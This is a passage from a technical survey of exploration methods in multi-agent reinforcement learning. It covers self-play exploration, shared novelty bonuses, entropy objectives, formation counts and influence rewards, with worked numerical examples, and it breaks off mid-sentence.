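In a competitive (zero-sum) game for two players, the same principle can backfire. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Loftin, Saha and colleagues, 2021) studied self-play, where one system trains both players. If each player assumes that an unexplored state could give it the maximum reward, the two cooperate to reach that state. Real opponents would never do this, so the system may explore situations that will not arise in serious play.

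A zero-sum variation on the prisoner's dilemma shows the mistake. Each player can cooperate or defect, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 0.5. The learner has tried every combination except joint cooperation. If it is optimistic, it assumes that joint cooperation would give both players 1, so it tries it. But the players' rewards must add up to zero, so they can't both get at least 0.5. One of them would always do better by defecting, so the learner could have ruled out joint cooperation without trying it.

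Loftin and colleagues call an algorithm strategically efficient if it explores only with strategies that could still be part of an equilibrium, given what it has observed. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Their algorithm, Strategic ULCB, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the first player's return for each pair of actions. In the optimistic version, the first player assumes it will get the upper bound and the second assumes the lower one, so both are drawn to actions with uncertain outcomes. In the strategic version, the first player assumes the upper bounds are correct and chooses the strategy that guarantees it the highest return against an opponent trying to minimize that return. The second player does the reverse with the lower bounds.

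To test this, they built a game with one target task and many decoys. The first player picks a task, but if it picks a decoy, the opponent can immediately force a draw. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. An optimistic learner values an unsolved decoy at up to 1, so it tries to solve it. The strategic learner soon finds that it can't guarantee more than 0.5 from a decoy and concentrates on the target.

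Each task was a 20-by-20 grid in which the player had to move right 19 times to reach the goal. An agent that went left or right at random would manage this about once in 524,288 attempts, so every decoy was expensive to solve. Loftin and colleagues measured progress by how far the learned strategies $\mu$ and $\nu$ were from an equilibrium:

$$\text{NashConv}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{\mu'} V^{\mu',\nu} - \inf_{\nu'} V^{\mu,\nu'}$$

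$V$ is the first player's expected return. If the best reply to $\nu$ earns 0.7 and $\mu$ guarantees 0.4, the distance is 0.3. The distance is zero at an equilibrium.

The number of samples the optimistic algorithms needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of decoys, which went from 10 to 30 to 50. The strategic algorithms hardly slowed down, and they learned faster with 50 decoys than the optimistic ones did with 10. This game favors the strategic algorithms, but they also learned faster in randomly generated games with no built-in decoys, where players took turns for five or six moves. Strategic ULCB keeps the worst-case protection that optimism offers, since its average distance from equilibrium is guaranteed to shrink like $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes.

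The algorithms require tables of states and actions, and both players must see the full state. The proof of strategic efficiency also assumes that actions have predictable outcomes. Environments like simulated football meet none of these conditions.

### A novelty bonus in football

*TiZero* (2023) trains teams of eleven to play Google Research Football, a simulated version of the game. The team first trains on a curriculum of increasingly difficult scenarios and then plays against earlier versions of itself. This self-play alternates between a Challenge phase, mainly against the most recent policy, and a Generalize phase, mainly against older policies that the team still struggles to beat. The full training run took about 40 days on hundreds of processors.

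Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Exploration*, asked whether better exploration could shorten training. They added random network distillation, which took the state of the whole match as input and gave every player the same bonus. Their opponents came from a pool of earlier policies, which gives the two sides less opportunity to start exploring together, as Loftin and colleagues' optimistic players do. They trained each version for about a week, with five random seeds.

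The original paper reported an 18.8% improvement in sample efficiency, which an August 2026 revision lowers to 13.3%. The figures for the bonus version are unchanged, but plain TiZero now passes all ten curriculum scenarios instead of an average of 7.6.

| Revised results | Plain TiZero | With the novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum scenarios passed | 10 | 10 |
| Rollouts per scenario | 275 | 262 |
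| Challenge phases passed | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rollouts per Challenge phase | 2,940 | 2,297 |
| Generalize phases passed | none reached | 0.25 |

The bonus version used 5% fewer rollouts (fixed batches of play) per curriculum scenario and 22% fewer per Challenge phase, an average of about 13% fewer. But it passed only half as many Challenge phases, and some of its runs passed none. With five seeds, these results are weak evidence that the bonus helps.

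The match results are also inconclusive. Against a scripted opponent of medium strength, the bonus version scored on 23% of its shots, compared with 5% for plain TiZero. But it took only 0.11 shots per match, so it scored about once in 40 matches, while plain TiZero scored about once in 28. Baghi and colleagues also tried an intrinsic reward that a network learned from the task reward. The team trained with it kept the ball far longer than the others, but it stopped advancing through the curriculum after eight scenarios and scored no goals.

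## Sharing what is new across a team

The football experiment gave every player the same novelty bonus. More often, each agent gets a bonus for whatever is new to it, regardless of what its teammates have seen, so agents end up searching the same places. Suppose two agents start in a hall with four unexplored rooms, and each keeps its own visit counts. When agent 1 searches the north room, its bonus for that room falls, but agent 2's bonus stays at its maximum, so agent 2 eventually searches the room too. By the time both agents' bonuses have run out, the pair has made eight searches to cover four rooms, and ten agents would have made forty.

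If the agents shared one set of counts, four searches would be enough. But some tasks require two agents to be in the same room, or require the second agent to learn for itself what the first one found. A bonus that drives the agents apart would make those tasks harder.

### Five ways to combine novelty

Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start with a novelty function for each agent. The value $f_j(o)$ measures how new observation $o$ is to agent $j$. It can come from visit counts or from random network distillation. When agent $i$ observes $o_i$, the system applies every agent's novelty function to that observation and combines the results into one reward:

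$$r^{\text{int}}_i = g_i\bigl(f_1(o_i), \dots, f_n(o_i)\bigr)$$

This only works if all agents have the same kind of observation. Iqbal and Sha want $g_i$ to meet two requirements:

- Coordinate-wise monotonicity: if an observation becomes less new to any agent, the reward for it should not rise. Formally, $\partial g_i/\partial f_j \ge 0$ for all $i$ and $j$.
- Inner-directedness: as an observation's novelty to agent $i$ approaches zero, agent $i$'s reward should approach zero too, however new the observation is to the others.

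A plain average of the agents' novelty values fails the inner-directedness requirement. If agent 2 stays in a cell that agent 1 never enters, the cell's novelty falls to 0 for agent 2 but stays at 1 for agent 1. The average never drops below 0.5, so agent 2 can collect that reward indefinitely. Iqbal and Sha's project page describes a run in which agents did this and stopped exploring.

"Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" proposes five rules instead. The independent rule rewards each agent by how new the observation is to that agent, as in the hall example. The minimum rule uses the lowest novelty that any agent assigns to the observation. The covering rule rewards an agent only when the observation is newer to it than to the average agent. The burrowing rule rewards an agent only when the observation is less new to it than to the average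 agent. The leader-follower rule applies burrowing to the first agent and covering to the rest.

*AdverSAR* (2022), which uses three of these rules in simulated search and rescue, writes them with an indicator function, which is 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the reward equals the agent's own novelty whenever the condition holds, covering becomes

$$g_i = f_i(o_i)\;\mathbb{1}\bigl[f_i(o_i) > \mu(o_i)\bigr]$$

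where $\mu$ is the average novelty across the team. Burrowing reverses the inequality. Take a cell with novelty 0.8 for agent 1 and 0.2 for agent 2, so that $\mu = 0.5$. On entering it, each agent gets:

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Covering | 0.8 | 0 |
| Burrowing | 0 | 0.2 |
| Leader-follower, agent 1 leading | 0 | 0 |

If agent 2 were the leader, the leader-follower reward would give 0.8 to agent 1 and 0.2 to agent 2. The leader would finish exploring an area it already knows, and the follower would enter after it.

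Burrowing leads an agent to explore even though it rewards the agent for going where it has already been. An agent that keeps working in one region finds new cells at the region's edge, has soon visited them more often than its teammates have, and continues until it reaches a dead end. Iqbal and Sha compare this to a depth-first search.

They present all five rules as meeting both requirements, but covering and burrowing can break the monotonicity requirement as they state it in words. Suppose a cell has novelty 0.5 for agent 1 and 0.8 for agent 2. The average is 0.65, so agent 1 gets no reward under covering. If agent 2 then visits the cell until its novelty for agent 2 is 0.2, the average falls to 0.35 and agent 1's reward for entering the cell jumps from 0 to 0.5, even though the cell has become less new to the team. This doesn't violate the derivative condition because the derivative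 is zero on both sides of the jump.

### A controller that picks the rule

Nobody can say in advance which rule suits a new task, so Iqbal and Sha simultaneously train a separate set of policies for each rule. Every policy can learn from one shared store of past experience because the algorithm can learn from actions that a different policy chose, and the system can compute the reward each rule would have given for any stored step. Training five sets of policies therefore takes no more environment steps than training one.

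At the start of each episode, a controller picks one rule for the whole team. It uses the Boltzmann formula at temperature 1, with a learned score for each rule in place of an action's estimated value. It then adjusts the scores according to the task reward the team earned. If all five scores are 0, each rule has a 20% chance. If one score rises to 2, its rule has a 65% chance and the others have 9% each. An entropy term keeps the controller from settling on one rule too early.

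The experiments involve finding treasure. In Task 1 the team has to collect every treasure on the map, in Task 2 all agents must collect the same treasure, and in Task 3 each agent must collect the one assigned to it. The gridworld version replaces 10% of actions with random ones and has wormholes that send agents back to the start. VizDoom is a three-dimensional game in which agents see small greyscale images. These are the average numbers of treasures found by two agents, over six runs, out of a possible 2:

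| | Independent | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing | Leader-follower | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, Task 1 | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| Gridworld, Task 2 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| Gridworld, Task 3 | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| VizDoom, Task 1 | 0.94 | 1.57 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 0.61 | 1.98 |
| VizDoom, Task 2 | 1.52 | 1.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.93 | 1.23 |
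| VizDoom, Task 3 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.64 |

Independent bonuses did badly in Task 1, where agents should spread out, and well in the gridworld version of Task 2, where they should not, though exploration is also easier in that version because wormholes open more slowly. Under the minimum rule, if one agent happens to be the first to explore every area with treasure, the other agent has no reason to visit those areas and never learns that the treasure exists. Covering did poorly throughout because agents kept switching regions.

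The controller did better than any single rule in Task 3. Iqbal and Sha looked at two of these runs and found that the controller switched to burrowing when the agents finally solved the task. Burrowing alone often commits an agent to the wrong region, but the controller can delay burrowing until the regions match the assigned treasures. It does worse when agents need to commit to a strategy from the start. With three agents in the gridworld version of Task 2, leader-follower found all 3 treasures in every run, while the controller averaged 1.80.

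The VizDoom agents chose their actions from images, but novelty was calculated from visit counts over binned map positions, so these results don't test whether the rules work when novelty is calculated from images.

Iqbal and Sha also tried treating the whole team as one agent, with a bonus for rare combinations of positions. The team learned less efficiently this way than with the controller in all three tasks.

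### A shared goal in a small part of the state

Counting combinations of positions works poorly because most combinations don't matter. In *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021) describe two agents that must push a heavy box to the wall of a 15-by-15 grid. The box moves only if both push in the same direction at once. The agents and the box each have 225 possible positions, which makes about 11.4 million combinations, but the reward depends only on the box's position.

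Their method, CMAE, looks for rare states in small parts of the state and sends the whole team to one of them:

1. The system treats the state as a list of variables, such as the box's horizontal position or whether a door is open. Each variable alone forms a "restricted space", and the system counts how often each of its values has occurred.
2. For each restricted space, it computes the entropy of those counts divided by the highest entropy possible. A result near 1 means that the values have occurred about equally often. The system picks a space at random, with a preference for low results.
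3. It draws a batch of past states and selects the one whose value in that space has the lowest count. This state becomes the goal for every agent.
4. Separate exploration policies train with a bonus for reaching the goal. The task policies learn from the same data but only from the task reward. Over training, the share of actions that the exploration policies choose falls to zero.
5. At intervals, the system adds spaces that combine the selected variables with one more, such as the box's horizontal and vertical positions together.

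For example, if a door has been open in 1% of past states, its normalised entropy is 0.08. If an agent has spent equal time in every column of the grid, the normalised entropy of its horizontal position is 1. CMAE would choose the door over the horizontal position about 71% of the time, and would then set a state with the door open as the goal. Since every goal is a past state, the team returns to states it has rarely visited and can find completely new ones only on the way or nearby.

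Liu and colleagues also prove how much a shared goal can speed up exploration in a simple matrix game. Two agents with five actions each can try all 25 joint actions in 25 steps if they always agree on the one they have tried least. Choosing at random takes about 95 steps on average because they repeat old combinations. If the reward depends on only one agent's action, searching the agents' actions separately reduces the time to find the best reward from order $l^2$ to order $l$, where $l$ is the number of actions per agent.

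CMAE solved the box task and two switch-and-door tasks in every run within 3 million steps. Ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning with a count bonus and two influence-based methods scored zero on all three. The count bonus used counts shared across the agents, so pooling counts wasn't enough to solve these tasks. When Liu and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the tasks, CMAE's advantage shrank, and in the box task ordinary Q-learning scored slightly higher than CMAE.

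In StarCraft battles where only a win gives a reward, CMAE won 48% of games with three marines against three and 44% with two marines against one zealot. QMIX with a count bonus won 12% and 20%. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points in the first battle. In a harder battle, where three units have to scatter five enemies and fight them one at a time, every method scored 0%. Without restricted spaces, which each cover only some of the state's variables, CMAE's win rate in the three-marine battle fell from 48% to 9%, so most of the benefit seems to come from searching a small part of the state. A state with $M$ variables has $2^M$ subsets, too many to search them all, so Liu and colleagues used only spaces with fewer than four variables.

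### Individual and joint entropy

CMAE uses entropy to choose where to explore. A team can also make state entropy the objective, but the designer must then decide whose visits to count. *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration* (Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli, 2025) compares three ways to define this objective. Joint entropy measures how evenly the team covers combinations of the agents' states. Individual entropy measures how evenly each agent covers its own states. Mixture entropy averages the agents' visit distributions and measures how even the result is.

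An example with two agents and two rooms is enough to show the difference. The table gives entropies in natural-log units, so an even split between the rooms has an entropy of 0.69.

| Behaviour | Joint | Individual (each) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent wanders between the rooms independently | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The agents swap rooms and are never together | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Agent 1 stays on the left, agent 2 on the right | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

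Only mixture entropy reaches its maximum when a team divides the rooms between its members. Joint entropy is higher when the agents produce many combinations, even if each agent covers ground that the other has already covered.

For a fixed set of policies and $n$ agents, Zamboni and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{H_{\text{joint}}}{n} \;\le\; \text{average } H_{\text{individual}} \;\le\; H_{\text{mixture}} \;\le\; H_{\text{joint}} + \log n$$

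The three objectives are therefore related, and mixture entropy can exceed joint entropy by at most $\log n$. But these entropies describe average behaviour over infinitely many episodes, and a real team may get only one episode. A second theorem bounds how far the result over $K$ episodes can differ from the long-run value. The bound grows with the square root of the number of states, which for joint entropy grows exponentially with the number of agents. With four agents on a 100-cell grid, the bound for joint entropy is 1,000 times the bound for individual entropy. The bound for mixture entropy is half the individual bound, because four agents in one episode provide roughly as much evidence as one agent in four episodes.

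These are upper bounds, so the actual gaps may be much smaller. The theorem also assumes that the objective changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the visit distribution. Exact entropy doesn't satisfy this when some states have a probability near zero, so the comparison is a guide that may not always hold.

Zamboni and colleagues tested the objectives on a two-room task with a door and switches, like the one described earlier. The agents first trained on entropy alone, in 50-step episodes. With joint entropy, they reached many combinations of positions but didn't explore the rooms evenly. With individual entropy, they concentrated on the area they could reach without help. With mixture entropy, they spread out over different areas. When the agents then had to learn a sparse-reward task in the same rooms, pretraining on mixture entropy helped, while pretraining on individual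 entropy made learning worse than no pretraining. Each result comes from four runs. All of them used two agents, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction that mixture entropy improves as teams grow.

High entropy also doesn't guarantee that a team learns anything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a single-agent example. An agent is in one of two possible worlds and can take one action, after which it stays where it lands. The action TEST always leads to state 0 in one world and to state 1 in the other, so taking it reveals which world the agent is in. The action RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability in both worlds. With a discount factor of 0.9, state entropy is 0.95 for RANDOM and 0.33 for TEST, so an agent that maximises state entropy chooses RANDOM and learns nothing about which world it is in.

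### Who gets the credit

If every agent gets the same team-wide score, an agent that finds something new gets no more than one that follows a teammate. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) points out this problem with a mixture-type team entropy score, which cannot show which policy added coverage that the others had not. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives* (Delos Reyes, Son and colleagues, 2022) addresses it by giving each agent a network that separately predicts the agent's own next observation and the next observations of the whole team. The agent's bonus is the sum of the two prediction errors, so part of it depends on the agent alone.

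Aydeniz and colleagues instead ask what would have changed if the agent had not moved. They define the counterfactual conditional likelihood (CCL) reward for agent $i$ as

$$\hat r_i = \log p(o^i_t \mid o^{-i}_t) - \log p(o^i_{t-1} \mid o^{-i}_t)$$

Here $o^{-i}_t$ stands for what all the teammates observe now. The reward is positive if the agent's new observation is more likely, given theirs, than its previous one would have been. Neither probability is available directly, so the system estimates them:

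1. A fixed random network turns each agent's observation into four numbers. Joining these for all agents gives the team's joint embedding.
2. To get the counterfactual, the system replaces agent $i$'s four numbers with those from the previous step and leaves the rest unchanged.
3. It finds the distance from each of the two joint embeddings to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the joint embeddings in memory. The larger distance becomes a shared radius.
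4. It looks only at agent $i$'s own past embeddings and counts how many lie within that radius of the new observation ($n_{\text{act}}$) and of the previous one ($n_{\text{cf}}$).
5. It computes $\psi(n_{\text{act}}+1) - \psi(n_{\text{cf}}+1)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.
6. It reverses the sign of this difference, applies the function $\ln(1+e^x)$ to make it positive, and caps the result at 5.
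7. It adds the joint embedding to the memory. To reduce noise, Aydeniz and colleagues average the reward over $k = 3$, 5 and 7.

Suppose the agent moves from a familiar spot with 12 neighbours to an unfamiliar one with 3. Step 5 gives $1.26 - 2.53 = -1.27$, and step 6 turns this into a reward of 1.52. If the agent moves the other way, step 5 gives $+1.27$ and the reward is 0.25. An agent that stands still has equal counts and gets $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

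The sign reversal in step 6 contradicts Aydeniz and colleagues' interpretation, which is that an agent gets more reward when its actual observation fits the team's joint behaviour better than the counterfactual does. With the sign reversed, the agent gets more reward when its observation fits worse, which is close to an ordinary novelty bonus for moving from familiar to unfamiliar ground.

Teammates also have less influence on the reward than its name suggests. They affect the radius in step 3, but the counts in step 4 come only from the agent's own history. If a teammate is somewhere unusual, the radius tends to grow for both counts, which makes the counts more alike and moves the reward towards 0.69. The formula does not directly lower an agent's reward for searching an area that a teammate has just searched.

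The reward still worked well in the experiments. In the main one, simulated rovers had to observe points of interest, and a point counted only if enough rovers were near it at the same time. With two points, teams had six to ten rovers, and each point required three to five. CCL consistently did better than a nearest-neighbour entropy bonus on each rover's own observations, which reached moderate scores. With a single point that required every rover in a team of three to six, the individual bonus failed, while rovers trained with CCL found the point and achieved high reward. Adding the individual bonus to CCL sped up learning with two points but helped less with one.

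CCL also did better in three games with three cooperating agents and an adversary. Aydeniz and colleagues report all results as learning curves averaged over ten runs. In the rover task, they multiplied the CCL bonus by a point's value when a rover came within range of that point. Their formula for the individual bonus has no such multiplier, so if the baseline ran without it, some of CCL's advantage in that task could come from the extra information about the task. The adversary games used no multiplier, so they are a cleaner comparison. None of the experiments compares CCL with other methods for pooling novelty, so they don't show whether it improves on a simple rule such as Iqbal and Sha's minimum.

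### Counting formations

*FoX* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of joint states by treating states as the same when the agents are in the same formation, meaning they are similarly arranged relative to one another. For each agent and a few selected teammates, FoX takes the difference between their observations and keeps only its length and a coarse code for its direction. The list of all these length and direction pairs is the formation $\mathcal{F}$. The team receives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N(\mathcal{F})}$, where $N(\mathcal{F})$ is the number of times that formation has occurred.

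If observations were just map positions, agents at (2, 3) and (5, 7) would be 5 units apart. Moving both ten cells to the right would leave the formation unchanged, so the bonus for the new place would be no higher. This is how the method reduces the search, but it also means that a team gets no extra reward for entering an undiscovered room in its usual formation.

Agents often can't see all their teammates, so FoX adds a second bonus that rewards them for being aware of the formation. A network compresses each agent's own history into a short code, and another network uses the codes to predict the next formation. The bonus is higher when the codes improve that prediction.

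Jo and colleagues compared exploration bonuses based on counts of joint observations, individual observations and formations on a StarCraft map with no task reward. The bonus for joint observations hardly fell, because nearly every combination was new, while the bonus for individual observations fell quickly everywhere. The formation bonus stayed high for rare formations and dropped for common ones. This test favours FoX, their formation-based method, because they also used formations to decide which states were rare.

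The task results are better evidence. FoX clearly beat the other methods on five of six StarCraft maps with sparser rewards than usual, and one competitor matched it on the sixth, the easiest. It also did best in four football scenarios with three to ten players, where the other methods included QMIX with counts of joint or individual observations. Each result comes from five runs. The StarCraft version still rewarded killing an enemy unit, unlike the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

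In the three-player football scenario, formations based on each agent's nearest and farthest teammates worked better than formations based on all teammates. Jo and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of teammates matters, but each agent has only two teammates, so both versions include the same ones. The difference must come from the order in which the system lists them, or from chance.

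### Reading teammates instead of asking them

The methods so far pool information during training. *Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025) considers agents that can't communicate and must infer what their teammates are doing by watching them. A plain curiosity bonus can keep agents watching teammates who are unpredictable, like the noisy TV, but a teammate's unexpected move may also reveal how the task works.

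The CERMIC method gives each agent a graph that models its teammates. The nodes represent the agent's estimates of what each teammate is doing, and the edges represent relative positions. A neural network summarises the graph, and the summary adjusts how much detail the agent's own curiosity model keeps about the current situation. If the inferred intentions are inconsistent with earlier ones and with the rewards the agent has received, CERMIC gives the summary less weight. This mostly happens early in training, when the estimates are poor.

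The bonus measures how much a new experience $e$ changes the curiosity model's parameters $\Theta$, given recent data $D$:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\Theta \mid e, D)\,\big\|\,p(\Theta \mid D)\bigr)}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If an experience shifts the estimate of one parameter by a full standard deviation and leaves its spread unchanged, the bonus is 0.71. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives 0.07. The bonus therefore becomes small once the model has nothing more to learn from a behaviour, even if that behaviour stays unpredictable. For a simplified class of linear environments, Pan and colleagues prove that the bonus stays within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of a standard optimism bonus, which shrinks as uncertainty falls. With neural networks, they can only approximate the formula.

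The paper tests CERMIC with two learning algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, against eight other methods. It reports the best result on 12 of 16 tasks, but its table lists only 15, with CERMIC ahead on 11 and tied on one when the better of its two versions is counted for each task. Some leads are tiny, such as 1.57 against 1.56 in a task where agents must disperse. The largest gains were in Melting Pot, a set of social games where rewards depend heavily on what others do. CERMIC learned more slowly at first than some of the other methods because the agents had to learn to model their teammates from scratch. Starting with a pre-trained model of teammates made learning much faster.

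### Communication and scale

The table compares what each method needs to compute its bonus during training and how it copes with larger teams.

| Method | What agents must share | What grows with the team |
|---|---|---|
| Iqbal and Sha | Every observation, for every agent's novelty function to judge | $n^2$ novelty values per step |
| Liu and colleagues (CMAE) | The full state and one set of counts | The number of possible restricted spaces |
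| Zamboni and colleagues (mixture entropy) | All visits, combined into one score per episode | Very little, since all agents share one map |
| Aydeniz and colleagues (CCL) | Four numbers per agent per step | The size of the joint embedding, $4n$ |
| Jo and colleagues (FoX) | Observation differences between selected agents | The number of possible formations |
| Pan and colleagues (CERMIC) | Nothing beyond the task reward | The graph of teammates that an agent can see |

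In a simulator, agents can easily share information during training. After training, Iqbal and Sha's agents must all use policies trained under the same rule, but they can agree on the rule before the episode starts. The amount of communication matters much more when physical robots learn while they work. A robot that sends a 48-by-48 image so its teammates can judge its novelty would have to send 2,304 numbers per step, though it could send just its position if novelty is based on visit counts. In *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024), each agent sends only one number per step, its own novelty.

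The evidence on larger teams is thin. Iqbal and Sha tested up to four agents, CMAE's experiments had two or three, and those on mixture entropy had two. Pan and colleagues tested teams of two to eight agents in a task where agents balance a load together. Between the smallest and largest teams, each agent's average contribution rose from 14.4 to 17.3 with CERMIC, but went from 12.3 to 12.1 with a curiosity bonus that ignored teammates. FoX and CCL both worked with ten agents, but CCL's joint embedding already has 40 numbers for a team that size, and Aydeniz and colleagues expect their estimates to become less accurate as teams grow.

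## Rewards for influencing other agents

Pooled novelty measures what is new to the team, but not how an agent's own actions helped a teammate. In the door task, the agent standing on the switch sees nothing new itself, but it lets its teammate enter an unexplored room. An influence reward is an intrinsic reward for having this kind of effect on another agent.

Researchers have measured the effect on the other agent's action, on the state it ends up in, or on the reward or novelty it goes on to gain. An agent can affect one of these without affecting all of them. If a teammate is already pushing against a closed door, opening the door doesn't change the teammate's action, but it does change where the teammate ends up. Whether the teammate gains anything depends on what is behind the door.

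### Influence on actions

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent $k$ when its action changes what another agent $j$ is likely to do. They compute the reward by asking how $j$ would have acted if $k$ had done something else:

1. Agent $k$ takes action $a_k$. Agent $j$ can see this, and its policy gives the probabilities $p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)$ for its own action.
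2. The system replaces $a_k$ with other actions that $k$ could have taken, keeps everything else the same, and looks up $j$'s probabilities in each case.
3. It averages these probabilities, weighted by how likely $k$ was to take each action. The result, $p(a_j \mid s_j)$, is how $j$ would act if it didn't take $k$'s choice into account.
4. The reward is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, summed over the other agents:

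$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\big\|\,p(a_j \mid s_j)\bigr)$$

Suppose $j$ can go left or right. After $k$'s action it goes left with probability 0.9, and on average it goes left with probability 0.5. The reward is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If $k$'s action made no difference, the reward would be 0. If it made $j$ certain to go left, the reward would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

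Averaged over the actions that $k$ might take, this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions:

$$I(A_k; A_j \mid s) = \sum_{a_k} p(a_k \mid s)\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(a_j \mid a_k, s)\,\big\|\,p(a_j \mid s)\bigr)$$

If $k$ has two equally likely actions, and $j$ goes left 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other, both actions give an influence reward of 0.37. If $k$ instead takes the first action 90% of the time, $j$'s average probability of going left rises to 0.82, so the common action gives only 0.03 and the rare one gives 1.24. An agent that always did the same thing would get no influence reward. The reward therefore encourages $k$ to use different actions that $j$ responds to differently, so the actions work roughly as signals.

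The basic version requires access to $j$'s policy during training. It also requires the influencing agents to act first at each step, so the agents they influence can't influence them in return.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games with five agents, where each agent gets +1 for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so picking too fast ruins the harvest for everyone. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by letting others do the cleaning or hold back from picking, but all the agents do better if more of them cooperate.

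| Final reward, all agents together | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning agents (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion, the best earlier method, penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the group's, so agents have to see each other's rewards. The influence agents need to see only each other's actions. All three influence versions did better than the standard agents, but none beat inequity aversion in both games.

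The results come from the best settings found for each method, with five random seeds. Jaques and colleagues left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because apples are easier to preserve with one fewer picker, which inflates the score. They also trained agents that could see the others' actions but had no influence reward. These agents did better than the standard agents but worse than the influence agents, so the extra information explains only part of the gain.

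In one high-scoring Cleanup run, only one agent received the influence reward. It moved only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered around as they waited for apples. When it set off, a teammate that couldn't see the apple could infer that there was one, and when it didn't head for the apple patch, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. Nobody had designed these signals, but the best Cleanup setting also rewarded agents for being influenced, so the receivers had an extra reason to respond.

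In the version with a learned model, agents don't need access to each other's policies. Each agent trains a network to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view of the game. It then uses this network to predict what the others would have done if it had acted differently, and computes its reward from these predictions. Because the effect now appears one step later, every agent can influence every other. The predictions are less reliable for agents out of sight, so an agent is rewarded only for influencing agents it can see, which may encourage agents to stay close together. Training the same network without using it for a reward helped less than using it for one.

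### Influence by obstructing or misleading

The influence reward doesn't depend on whether the change is good for the other agent. If $k$'s action lowers $j$'s probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.1, the reward is again 0.37. If the apples are on the left, $k$ gets the same reward for keeping $j$ away from them as for leading $j$ to them. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others non-cooperatively, and that the outcome may depend on the environment and the balance between task reward and influence reward.

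In a small test from the same work, one agent was trapped in a box, and the other could either open it or keep eating apples. Agents with only the task reward never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. This shows that the influence reward can produce helpful behaviour, but the apples never ran out, so an agent lost almost nothing by freeing a rival, and the only special action available was a helpful one.

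Their main reply to the objection is a version in which agents influence each other through messages. Each agent sends a symbol at every step, and the other agents receive it at the next step. The influence reward trains only the policy that chooses symbols, while the policy that chooses actions learns from the task reward alone. A listener can ignore messages and will learn to act on them only if doing so increases its own reward, so a speaker must send useful messages to have influence.

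The evidence fits this argument. Influence was above its average on fewer than 10% of steps, as one would expect if listeners respond only when a message is relevant. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were influenced more often tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But the correlation doesn't prove that the messages helped, because runs in which training went well could produce both listeners that respond to messages and high rewards.

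The reply doesn't apply to physical influence, because an agent can ignore a message but not a teammate standing in a doorway. Jaques and colleagues add that the reply may depend on agents meeting repeatedly. A speaker that lies will lose its influence over time, but a listener that meets it only once has no chance to learn that it lies.

Even with repeated encounters, listeners may tolerate some lies. Suppose a listener gains 1 by following a true message about an apple and loses 0.5 in wasted time by following a false one. It does better by following the messages than by ignoring them as long as more than a third are true. Whether a speaker would take advantage of this by lying depends on its other rewards. In the best Cleanup setting, the message policy received no task reward, so the speaker gained nothing by misdirecting a rival. In the best Harvest setting, the message policy did receive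 task reward, and agents in Harvest compete for the same apples, so a speaker could gain by lying. The experiments measured how consistently symbols matched the speaker's actions, but not how often they misled listeners.

### Influence on the next state

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, look at where the other agent ends up. Their first method, exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI), starts with agents that each have an ordinary count-based novelty bonus. It then gives agent 1 an extra reward of

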